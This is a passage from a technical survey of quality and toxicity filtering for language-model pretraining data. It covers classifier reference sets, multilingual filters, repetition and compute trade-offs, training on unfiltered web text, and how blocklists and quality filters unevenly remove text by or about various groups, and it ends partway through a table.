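Nait Saada and colleagues go further and argue that filtered web text can be better than the reference set itself, even when there is plenty of both. To get a large enough reference set, they used an OpenOrca classifier to select the top 20% of the web corpus. They then trained a second classifier on that selection and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. But their "reference set" was loosely filtered web text, so the result may only repeat the finding that stricter filters raise scores, and it doesn't show that filtered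 web text beats carefully edited text.

*DataComp-LM* has more direct evidence that curated sources may add little to well-filtered web text. Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to C4 raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9. That drop is small, given that each result comes from a single run.

### Length bias and a test of "quality"

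A classifier can use any difference between its two sets of examples, including ones unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier gave short pages higher scores. Removing the shortest documents from OpenOrca did not fix this bias, which disappeared only when they also chose web examples of similar length.

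They also tested whether the scores measure quality more generally. They reasoned that clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it may predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This could not happen with unlimited training, but real training is imperfect.

To check that the test worked, the team made text worse by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents. Models trained on less shuffled text mostly predicted the more shuffled text better than models trained on that text did. The classifier's scores did not show this pattern. When the team divided the web corpus into bands by score, some middle bands were better training text than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, even for predicting text in those two bands. This may be because the middle bands were more varied.

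This is strong evidence that the score is not a general scale from dirty to clean. It doesn't show that high-scoring text is useless, because a model can learn something valuable from a page even if that page doesn't help it predict other pages. The experiments also used small models and one type of classifier, a logistic regression on embeddings.

### Separate standards for separate topics

A pipeline with a single quality cut-off ranks calculus lessons against history essays. Some recent pipelines avoid this by grouping pages by topic first, as Olmo 3's did before selecting which pages to repeat.

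Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes separate pipelines for mathematics, code, other science and technology, and general English. In each, a language model rates a few thousand sample pages from 0 to 4, using a prompt written for that topic. The team uses these ratings to judge possible filters:

*efficiency = (average rating of the kept text − average rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed*

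A filter that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average rating from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 0.5. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The measure accounts for how much text is lost, but it depends entirely on the language model's ratings. The separate pipelines preserved a lot of technical text, since Gopher-style rules at their usual settings would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the finished collections of technical web pages.

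Google's *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) also uses topics, but to save computing. It groups similar pages into a tree of clusters, and a language model rates a few pages from each cluster with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The method keeps a cluster if nearly all the sampled pages are rated good, drops it if nearly all are rated bad, and otherwise splits it and samples again. Models trained on the result beat models trained on random pages or on pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but the team calls the second comparison inconclusive because different language models supplied the ratings. The method can lose a good page if most of the other pages in its cluster are bad.

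Other developers combine several scores. MuRating, for example, merges the scores of several English classifiers and extends them to 17 languages. Combining scores makes sense because Nait Saada and colleagues found that no reference set was best for every benchmark. But an average of several scores can still be wrong for a particular subject. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) compared quality measures with later performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and found that some measures scored worse data higher for certain combinations of field and model. That study started from existing models, so its results may not carry over to pretraining.

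### Classifiers for other languages

Many languages have too little carefully edited text to train a classifier of their own. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) trains one classifier for each of 20 larger languages and treats text as high quality if it is structured and rich in knowledge. Models trained on the resulting corpus, FineWeb2-HQ, performed about as well as models trained on the full FineWeb2 while using as little as 15% of the tokens.

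For smaller languages, developers use multilingual embedding models, which give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings in different languages. A classifier built on these numbers can score text in languages that weren't in its training examples.

In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on DCLM's English examples and used it to filter French text. When that text came from FineWeb2, filtering raised the average score on six reasoning tests, translated into French, from 51.6 to 54.2. Bilingual models trained on the filtered text also gained about one point on French regional tests.

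Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on examples pooled from many languages. It beat single-language classifiers in Spanish (38.6 against 37.5) and Chinese (42.4 against 41.9), but not in French. A French model scored 41.5 with a classifier trained only on Nordic languages and 40.9 with a French one. That gap is smaller than the 0.8 points by which French scores moved when the team changed the random seed used to sample the classifier's examples. The Nordic classifier also relied on an embedding model that had already learned French. The team can't tell whether the classifier detects good content or shared formatting, such as Wikipedia's markup.

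The same team made the negative examples harder by replacing random web pages with fluent pages that an earlier classifier had scored slightly above average. This raised the French score from 40.9 to 41.7. Keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% raised the pooled classifier's French score more, from 40.6 to 42.1, so the usual cut-off may be too strict.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, October 2026) extended the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers to more than 100 languages. A language model translated about five million web pages into English, and the English classifiers scored the translations. The researchers then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. The table shows average benchmark scores.

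| Text used | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2, no quality classifier | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| FineWeb2-HQ and its English counterpart | 40.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Pooled classifier | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

The classifiers performed about equally well. The gains are smaller for the larger models partly because those models used the filtered text only in the last stage of training.

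English standards might favour English-speaking culture, so Sabolčec and colleagues also tested the largest model's cultural knowledge. The model scored 61.6 with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, 61.4 with the pooled one, and 59.3 with a version trained only on English pages. The team concludes that the adaptation itself adds no cultural bias. But the test includes no matching model trained on unfiltered text, so it can't rule out a bias that the classifiers share.

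For languages outside the largest 100, the team had no training test. It compared the scores with ratings from three large language models and found a positive correlation in nearly every case. It is uncertain how well those models can judge such rare languages.

### More knowledge, or text that resembles the tests

The gains from classifiers are very uneven across benchmarks. These are the one-billion-parameter results from Sabolčec and colleagues.

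| Benchmark | No quality classifier | Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | Adapted DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 38.8 | 49.0 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| MMLU in several languages | 27.4 | 29.9 | 28.5 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 28.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 54.3 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 40.9 | 41.2 | 41.4 |

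Scores on school science questions rise by 6 to 10 points, while scores on regional knowledge, common sense and logic rise by about one point or less. This is as expected, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt targets school-level knowledge and ARC's questions come from school exams. The link to the tests is more direct in some multilingual work. The reference sets for FineWeb2-HQ and the pooled classifier include questions from MMLU and INCLUDE, and both teams also test their models on versions of those benchmarks. The classifiers learn to give higher scores to pages that resemble the questions, though the questions themselves don't enter the training text this way.

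Copied test questions probably don't explain the gains. Li and colleagues removed the passages in DCLM-Baseline that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7.

Some of the DCLM-Baseline model's lead over the FineWeb-Edu model on MMLU may come from familiarity with the test format. DCLM's reference set consists largely of questions and answers, and the lead almost disappeared when the evaluation compared whole answers instead of answer letters. The part that disappeared seems to reflect practice with multiple choice more than extra knowledge.

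There is also evidence of real learning. Penedo and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary running text, a test that involves no questions. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better, while the FineWeb model did better on Reddit and general web pages. Each model had learned more about the kind of text its corpus favoured.

For school subjects, the two explanations mostly overlap, because a page that resembles a biology question usually teaches some biology. They differ for knowledge that few benchmarks test, such as how to repair a roof or who won a regional football league. A classifier could remove most of that knowledge without lowering any score in the table. To measure the loss, researchers would have to write questions from the pages the classifier rejected.

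## Whether filtering still helps with more computing power

Data ablations favour strict filters because every model trains on the same number of tokens, and even the strictest filter leaves enough text to supply them. When the number of tokens is fixed, the model should learn as much as possible from each one.

A developer with far more computing power can run out of filtered text, and then has to train the model on the same text again or on pages that the filter rejected. Many experiments avoid this problem. Nait Saada and colleagues, for example, used only filter cut-offs that left enough text to train without repetition.

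### Repeating the filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, directly compared training on DCLM-Baseline with training on the DataComp-LM team's reproduction of RefinedWeb. A classifier had selected DCLM-Baseline's pages from this reproduction, which is roughly ten times larger. Some models were trained on one pass over the larger corpus and others on up to ten passes over the filtered text, for the same total number of tokens.

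Heavy repetition hurt at first, because a model that sees the same text many times starts to memorise it. Raising the weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, remedied this. The table shows CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text.

| Passes over the text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
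|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual setting, training for ten passes over the same text scored 6.1 points lower than training on fresh text. With the best setting, the gap fell to 2.7 points, and the repeated text beat a single pass over RefinedWeb. The result held at several smaller budgets, and the lead was larger on MMLU than on CORE.

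Repeating a filtered set could do worse than one pass over RefinedWeb when the set was too small and the model was large for the number of tokens it trained on. Fang and colleagues also expect the advantage of filtering to reverse if text becomes much scarcer than computing power. A few passes over RefinedWeb would then probably beat a great many over DCLM-Baseline.

### A reversal in image models

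Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already observed such a reversal, though in models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs, and a popular filter kept the roughly 10% whose captions fit the images well.

After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model with filtered data scored 7.5 points higher than the model with unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model with unfiltered data scored higher. By then, the model with filtered data had gone through its data about 35 times, and the other model had gone through its data fewer than four times.

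Goyal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how quickly an example loses its value. If *b* is the value of an example the first time a model trains on it, its value after *k* earlier viewings is:

*b × (1/2)^(k/τ)*

τ is the number of repetitions that halves an example's value. Suppose filtered examples start out twice as valuable as unfiltered ones and τ is 10. After ten viewings, a filtered example is worth as much as a fresh unfiltered one, and after that, the rejected data is the better choice. The best filter therefore depends on the computing budget. With another filter, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best in short training runs, and keeping 40% worked best in long ones.

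The figure of 35 passes may not apply to text. These image models learn by comparing examples with one another, so a set ten times larger offers about a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues point out that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool.

Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressive filtering could lower a GPT-like model's scores on many tasks. Gao suspected that a very strict filter selects text for the quirks of its quality measure rather than for actual quality, a problem that more text wouldn't solve.

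### Training on everything

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues asked whether a language model with enough computing power would do best with no filter at all. Training on all of Common Crawl would have taken far more resources than they had, so they scaled the problem down. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, filtered them, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many lengths of time. For each version of the text, they looked for the best result that any model size and training length could reach, regardless of how much computing power it took.

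The main measure was average loss on held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. All three datasets are clean English text, so the measure gives no obvious advantage to a model trained on raw web pages.

On the smallest sample, the team compared five filters, from single rules to the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline, which leaves only about 2% of the tokens. The outcome depended on the size of the model:

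- **15 million parameters:** The unfiltered text lost to every filter except DCLM-Baseline. It was still behind after 100 billion training tokens, and the team doubts that it would ever catch up.
- **330 million parameters or more:** The unfiltered text overtook all five filters after enough training, and did so earlier in larger models.
- **One billion parameters:** The unfiltered text gave the lowest loss of all, 3.37.

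The unfiltered text was the worst of the six versions with little computing power and the best with the most. At every budget, at least two other versions beat the version that used only the repetition filter.

This is less surprising given that the unfiltered sample contains all the text that any of the filters would keep. With enough passes over it, a model trains on the good pages as often as is useful. The other pages also seemed to help large models. Most of that extra text fails the English filter, yet it improved predictions of English.

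The first comparison used only about 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, 2% of the original 670 million, which may have put the filtered text at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb-style rules had left. Models trained on the unfiltered text still performed better when they were large enough and trained for long enough. The team also tuned the weight decay of its models, so the filtered text had the benefit of the remedy that Fang and colleagues had found.

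### Random strings and shuffled words

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the smallest sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took further pages from Common Crawl and shuffled the words in each one. In the most extreme version, the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample.

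Both kinds of junk harmed the smallest model at every dose. Random strings did less harm to larger models, compared with the clean sample, and a dose of 20% even improved their results slightly, perhaps because a little noise reduces memorising.

The shuffled pages were more useful. At 330 million parameters, every sample with shuffled text except the largest beat the original after about 11 billion training tokens. The model trained on the largest sample was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

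A shuffled page still contains the same words. If "The capital of France is Paris" becomes "Paris of is capital France The", a model can still learn that France, Paris and capitals are related. The shuffled pages were also new, so they added information that another pass over the original sample could not.

### Why the size of the model matters

Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of this behaviour. Imagine that the training text consists of *k* tasks, each with its own rule for predicting an output from an input. The inputs of different tasks never overlap, so it is always possible to tell the tasks apart. The predictor is a matrix of rank *r*, which means that it can represent at most *r* independent patterns. With unlimited data, the lowest error it can reach is:

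*error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ + unavoidable noise*

The numbers σ₁ to σₖ measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if its task occurs more often. The predictor learns only the *r* strongest patterns.

In an invented example, the training text contains two unrelated patterns, one from good text and one from junk, which differ only in how common they are. If junk makes up 80% of the text, σ² might be 0.8 for the junk pattern and 0.2 for the good one. A predictor of rank 1 learns only the junk pattern, so its error is 0.2 above the noise. A predictor of rank 2 learns both patterns and has no extra error. Filtering out the junk would let the rank-1 predictor learn the good pattern, but it wouldn't help the rank-2 predictor, which learns that pattern anyway.

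The argument explains why large models tolerate junk, but not why shuffled pages improved them. It assumes unlimited data, in which case extra text can't help. It also assumes the model can distinguish good text from bad, which is impossible at the first word of a page. A 330-million-parameter model trained with shuffled pages had an advantage across whole documents but lost it at that position.

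### How much computing power it would take

The more text there is, the longer a model has to train before unfiltered text beats filtered text. The table shows how long a one-billion-parameter model had to train on unfiltered text to beat the best result from RefinedWeb-style filtering. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Size of the unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Training tokens |
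|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 100 billion |

The largest sample is 15 times the size of the smallest but took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters could win with the smallest sample but apparently never with the largest.

Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points to estimate how much computing power it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool to beat training on their RefinedWeb-style subset. One forecast assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio of the DeepSeek V4 model, and the other assumes four passes over the pool. Both give about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

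Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token. At 10³⁰ operations, the first forecast therefore implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on the pool about 42 times. The second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters trained on the pool four times.

Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossing would take about 2,000 times as much. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030, which is still a tenth of what the crossing requires. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, well below their estimate, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.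 Some Claude models may have used more, but even a run of 10²⁷ operations would be a thousand times too small.

The forecast is very uncertain, partly because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample. The fitted lines match their points closely, but each model size supplies only one point, so no line has more than five. Some of the crossings used to fit the lines are also estimates, because the training runs ended too early. The team made no such forecast for DCLM-Baseline, the stricter and more widely used kind of filtering.

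### What the small samples leave out

The "unfiltered" text here had already been extracted with resiliparse, so the result doesn't justify skipping extraction. Nobody has shown that the menus and footers in WET files would have equally little effect on a large model.

Duplicates may also matter more at full scale, because they are less common in small samples. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small pool, but 83% of one built from 20 times as many WARC files. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such copies can waste computing power, although the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters. It might therefore make sense for a developer to drop the quality filters but keep deduplication, a combination that the experiments on small samples can't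 assess.

Another weakness is the reliance on loss, which may understate a filter's value. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter can raise test scores without lowering loss. Mohri and colleagues did check three benchmarks: ARC's easy set, SocialIQA, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The trends were roughly the same as for loss but much noisier. Their models were too small for a useful test on MMLU, where strict filtering tends to help most.

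The pool also dates from before 2023 and probably contains little machine-generated text. Mohri and colleagues leave open whether larger amounts would do harm.

### False text that looks sound

A large model can learn to treat random strings as a separate kind of text. It can't do that with a well-written page that gives the wrong capital of France. Mohri and colleagues expect such pages to be harmful, and they derive a condition for when a filter would help. Let *p* be the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, *c* the share of that correct text that the filter keeps, and *w* the share of wrong text that it keeps. The improvement in the model's loss on that question is then:

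*improvement = −log(p + (1 − p) × w/c)*

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong text than of the correct text. Suppose it keeps 10% of the wrong text and 20% of the correct text. The loss falls by 0.29 if half the original text is correct, but by only 0.03 if 95% is correct, because there is little wrong text to remove. A very strict filter that kept 10% of the wrong text and 5% of the correct text would make the model worse.

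To see which case is closer to reality, the team searched Common Crawl for pages on MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted it. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The averages were 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy, and 5.89 and zero in world religions.

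The check was brief and favoured subjects with rare, easily searched keywords. The results might be much worse for diet advice or election rumours. But this isn't a strong reason to keep today's filters, because they can't directly detect false claims in fluent text.

### Tests and practice since May 2026

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixed unfiltered text (DCLM-Pool) and filtered text (DCLM-Baseline) in five proportions and trained models on them. When the number of passes over the data was the same, a larger share of filtered text always gave a lower loss. But the filter removes over 97% of the pool, so they also compared one pass over unfiltered text with 32 passes over filtered text, and the unfiltered text gave better results. They think a moderately strict filter would probably do better than both.

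These models used only 80 million parameters at a time, so the test supports the general argument but doesn't confirm the forecast. It also doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, who stopped at ten passes and compared DCLM-Baseline with text that had already been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. In the same experiments, Jha and colleagues found that four passes over the same text noticeably harmed these models, while ordinary models could take about eight. Randomly switching off parts of the model during training helped, but raising the weight decay made no clear difference. Strictly filtered text has to be repeated sooner, so these findings should favour looser filters. But the result that Mohri and colleagues forecast may also require dozens of passes over the unfiltered pool, and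 they tested only ordinary models.

Developers still filter, though some now vary the strictness by subject. Reflection AI uses separate pipelines for its Beam model. The one for mathematics has no quality classifier, and the one for code rejects a page that fails its final rules only if the page also has a low quality score.

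## Whose text and which topics the filters remove

A filter can improve a model's average score while removing far more text by or about some groups of people than others. Filters for offensive text are the best-known example, but quality filters also favour certain authors and subjects, usually without their developers intending it.

### Word blocklists

A word blocklist filter compares every word on a page with a list and drops the page if it finds a match. C4 used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", also known as the Shutterstock list, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. When the list is used to filter a corpus, a false match removes a whole page rather than a single suggestion.

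The lookup ignores context. "Sex" is on the list, so the filter removes a clinic's advice on contraception along with pornography. If a slur is listed, the filter removes a racist rant that uses it, a news report that quotes the rant, and a friendly post by someone from the group that has reclaimed the word. A hateful page passes if it avoids the listed words or disguises them with asterisks.

The rule also removes long pages much more often, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. If every token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a 430-token page would be removed about 4% of the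 time and a 1,400-token page about 13%.

The list also affected how the T5 model splits words. T5's English vocabulary came from the cleaned corpus, which had no pages containing "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be abusive, and the pipeline drops text that scores above a threshold. Dolma's classifier is a fastText model trained on the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of comments that people labelled as toxic or harmless. It averages the vectors of a text's pieces, as a language identifier does, and labels the text toxic or non-toxic.

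This allows for some context, since the medical words in the clinic's advice can outweigh "sex". But an average mostly ignores word order, and the classifier reproduces the judgements in its training examples. If annotators often marked comments in a certain dialect as toxic, features of that dialect will also raise the toxicity score of harmless text.

Classifiers also disagree about what is toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran three of them on the same sentences from Common Crawl in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. Perspective API, a widely used online service, flagged 459 sentences, the open-source tool profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Some of this difference depends on the chosen thresholds. Still, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so two corpora filtered for toxicity with different classifiers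 may have lost quite different text.

### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages the list had removed and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The team then searched for 22 word patterns that refer to identities, such as "Muslim", "female" and "bisexual", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientations had the strongest association, above those for race and ethnicity. In a manual check of 50 pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

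The blocklist also affected some dialects more than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's most likely variety of English with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets, whose locations had been matched with census data on race and ethnicity.

| Most likely variety | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
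| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The difference in removal rates is large, but it rests on a classifier built for tweets, which later checks found unreliable on web pages.

Offensive-text filters may not be the main reason that minority language is rare in corpora. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, includes a case study of Dolma. A language model predicted the slang examples better when their quality scores were higher, but how well it predicted them had no significant correlation with their toxicity scores. *SLAyiNG* suggests that quality filters, not toxicity classifiers, may be keeping the slang out. The correlation with quality is weak evidence, because text with a high quality score may be closer to standard prose and so easier to predict regardless of filtering.

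### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested a quality filter on writing from places with known incomes and education levels. They followed OpenAI's description to rebuild GPT-3's classifier and its reference set of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages. They then used the classifier to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

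For 968 of the schools, they could relate the average score to school records and census data. With the other factors held equal, each of these differences went with a score about one percentage point higher:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas;
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree;
- local homes worth twice as much;
- four times as many students.

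Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county and another is in a fully rural one. If the urban area also has 70% college graduates instead of 20%, homes worth four times as much, and a school four times as large, the published estimates imply a gap of about 13 points between the schools' scores. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's surroundings are a poor guide to its score. The sample also includes only schools that used one website template.

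Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter recognises better writing, which may be more common in schools with more money, by comparing its scores with other standards of quality. The scores did not differ significantly between news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's score depended far more on the question than on the examiner's grade, with which it had a correlation of only 0.12. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction. The filter appears to have learned the subjects and style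 of its reference set rather than a general standard of good writing, though the two may overlap.

For GPT-3, OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a lower score made a page less likely to enter the corpus but did not rule it out.

### Who the authors say they are

School newspapers are a narrow kind of text. For a wider test, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used pages on which site owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots and paired each description with another page from the same site. From the descriptions they extracted interests, occupations and places, and then ran ten quality and language filters on the paired pages. Gopher's rules produced these extremes:

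| Grouped by | Smallest share removed | Largest share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | law, 19% | women's fashion, 47% |
| Role | counsellor, 16% | jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

The rules remove many pages by fashion shops and designers, probably because these pages consist largely of pictures, product names and specifications. Little ordinary prose remains once an extraction tool has discarded the pictures. Removal rates differ much less between regions than between interests or occupations.

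Lucy and colleagues simulated filtering pages by classifier score. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, a GPT-3-style classifier filtered out 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they kept only the top 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. With only Wikipedia as the reference set, keeping the top 10% favoured composers and sopranos. Occupations with less prestige scored slightly lower overall, but the link was weak.

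Almost every filter kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, even within the same topic. The team had expected organisations to score better because they can pay editors. Gopher's rules, for instance, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Pages by organisations tended to be shorter, with more repetition and fewer common function words.

An author's location affects language filtering more than other kinds of filtering. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because of foreign names and bilingual text. Asian sites still scored lowest on all four language identifiers after controlling for topic. A country's economic output had no significant link with its scores, so national wealth alone does not explain the differences.

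Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately, but real pipelines combine several. They also started with pages that had passed a loose English test, so the most affected authors may be missing from their data.

### African American Language in newer corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured African American Language in a dozen open corpora, using the same tweet-based classifier as Dodge and colleagues. The corpora included RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered pool of Common Crawl text, and the original RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model.

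| Corpus | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

C4's blocklist removed 37% of these documents, close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues had found. But they made up only 0.11% of C4 even without the blocklist, so it can't be the main reason they are so rare. Their share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of their share of FineWeb, which is consistent with FineWeb-Edu's classifier selecting educational text over everyday language.

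All these shares are rough. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from the C4 versions. They found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the texts at every reported level of classifier confidence, and in only 23% of those where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The true shares may therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also misses many real examples. The removal rates are also uncertain, because some of the removed "dialect" may have been keyword spam.

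In their main test of filters, Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove pages classified as African American Language than pages classified as White-aligned. Classifier errors weaken this result. The test used only pages classified with at least 0.8 confidence, but in C4, fewer than a third of the texts classified as African American Language at that level had features of the dialect. Some filters may therefore have been rejecting misclassified pages, such as lists of names.

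Another test used interview transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics to avoid the classifier's errors on web pages. Most filters favored the transcripts of natural speech, which are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, adding text that the dialect's speakers produced and agreed to share would improve the dialect's representation more than relaxing a filter would.

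### Mentions of women and transgender people

A filter can also remove text about people, regardless of who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages from an August 2024 crawl. In each sample they found, on average, 128,000 mentions of people who have entries in Wikidata, a public database. They measured how many of these mentions seven filters removed. The table uses their term "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

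| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
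| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, while the other list and the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. These filters mostly removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from text the filters were meant to remove.

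Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the whole sample before filtering. The Shutterstock list lowers that share slightly, to 21.2% (calculated from the table), while the quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages raises it to 24.7%. These figures cover only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, and the effect on text about ordinary people might be different.

Quality filters kept sentences flagged as offensive at a higher rate than sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 90.5% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences. The Reddit-based filter kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. Some of the flagged sentences were harmless, because word lists make mistakes, but these results don't support using a quality filter in place of a filter for offensive text.

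In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four pretraining filters on sentences that mentioned a gender identity or region.

| Filter | Flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people | Flagged sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
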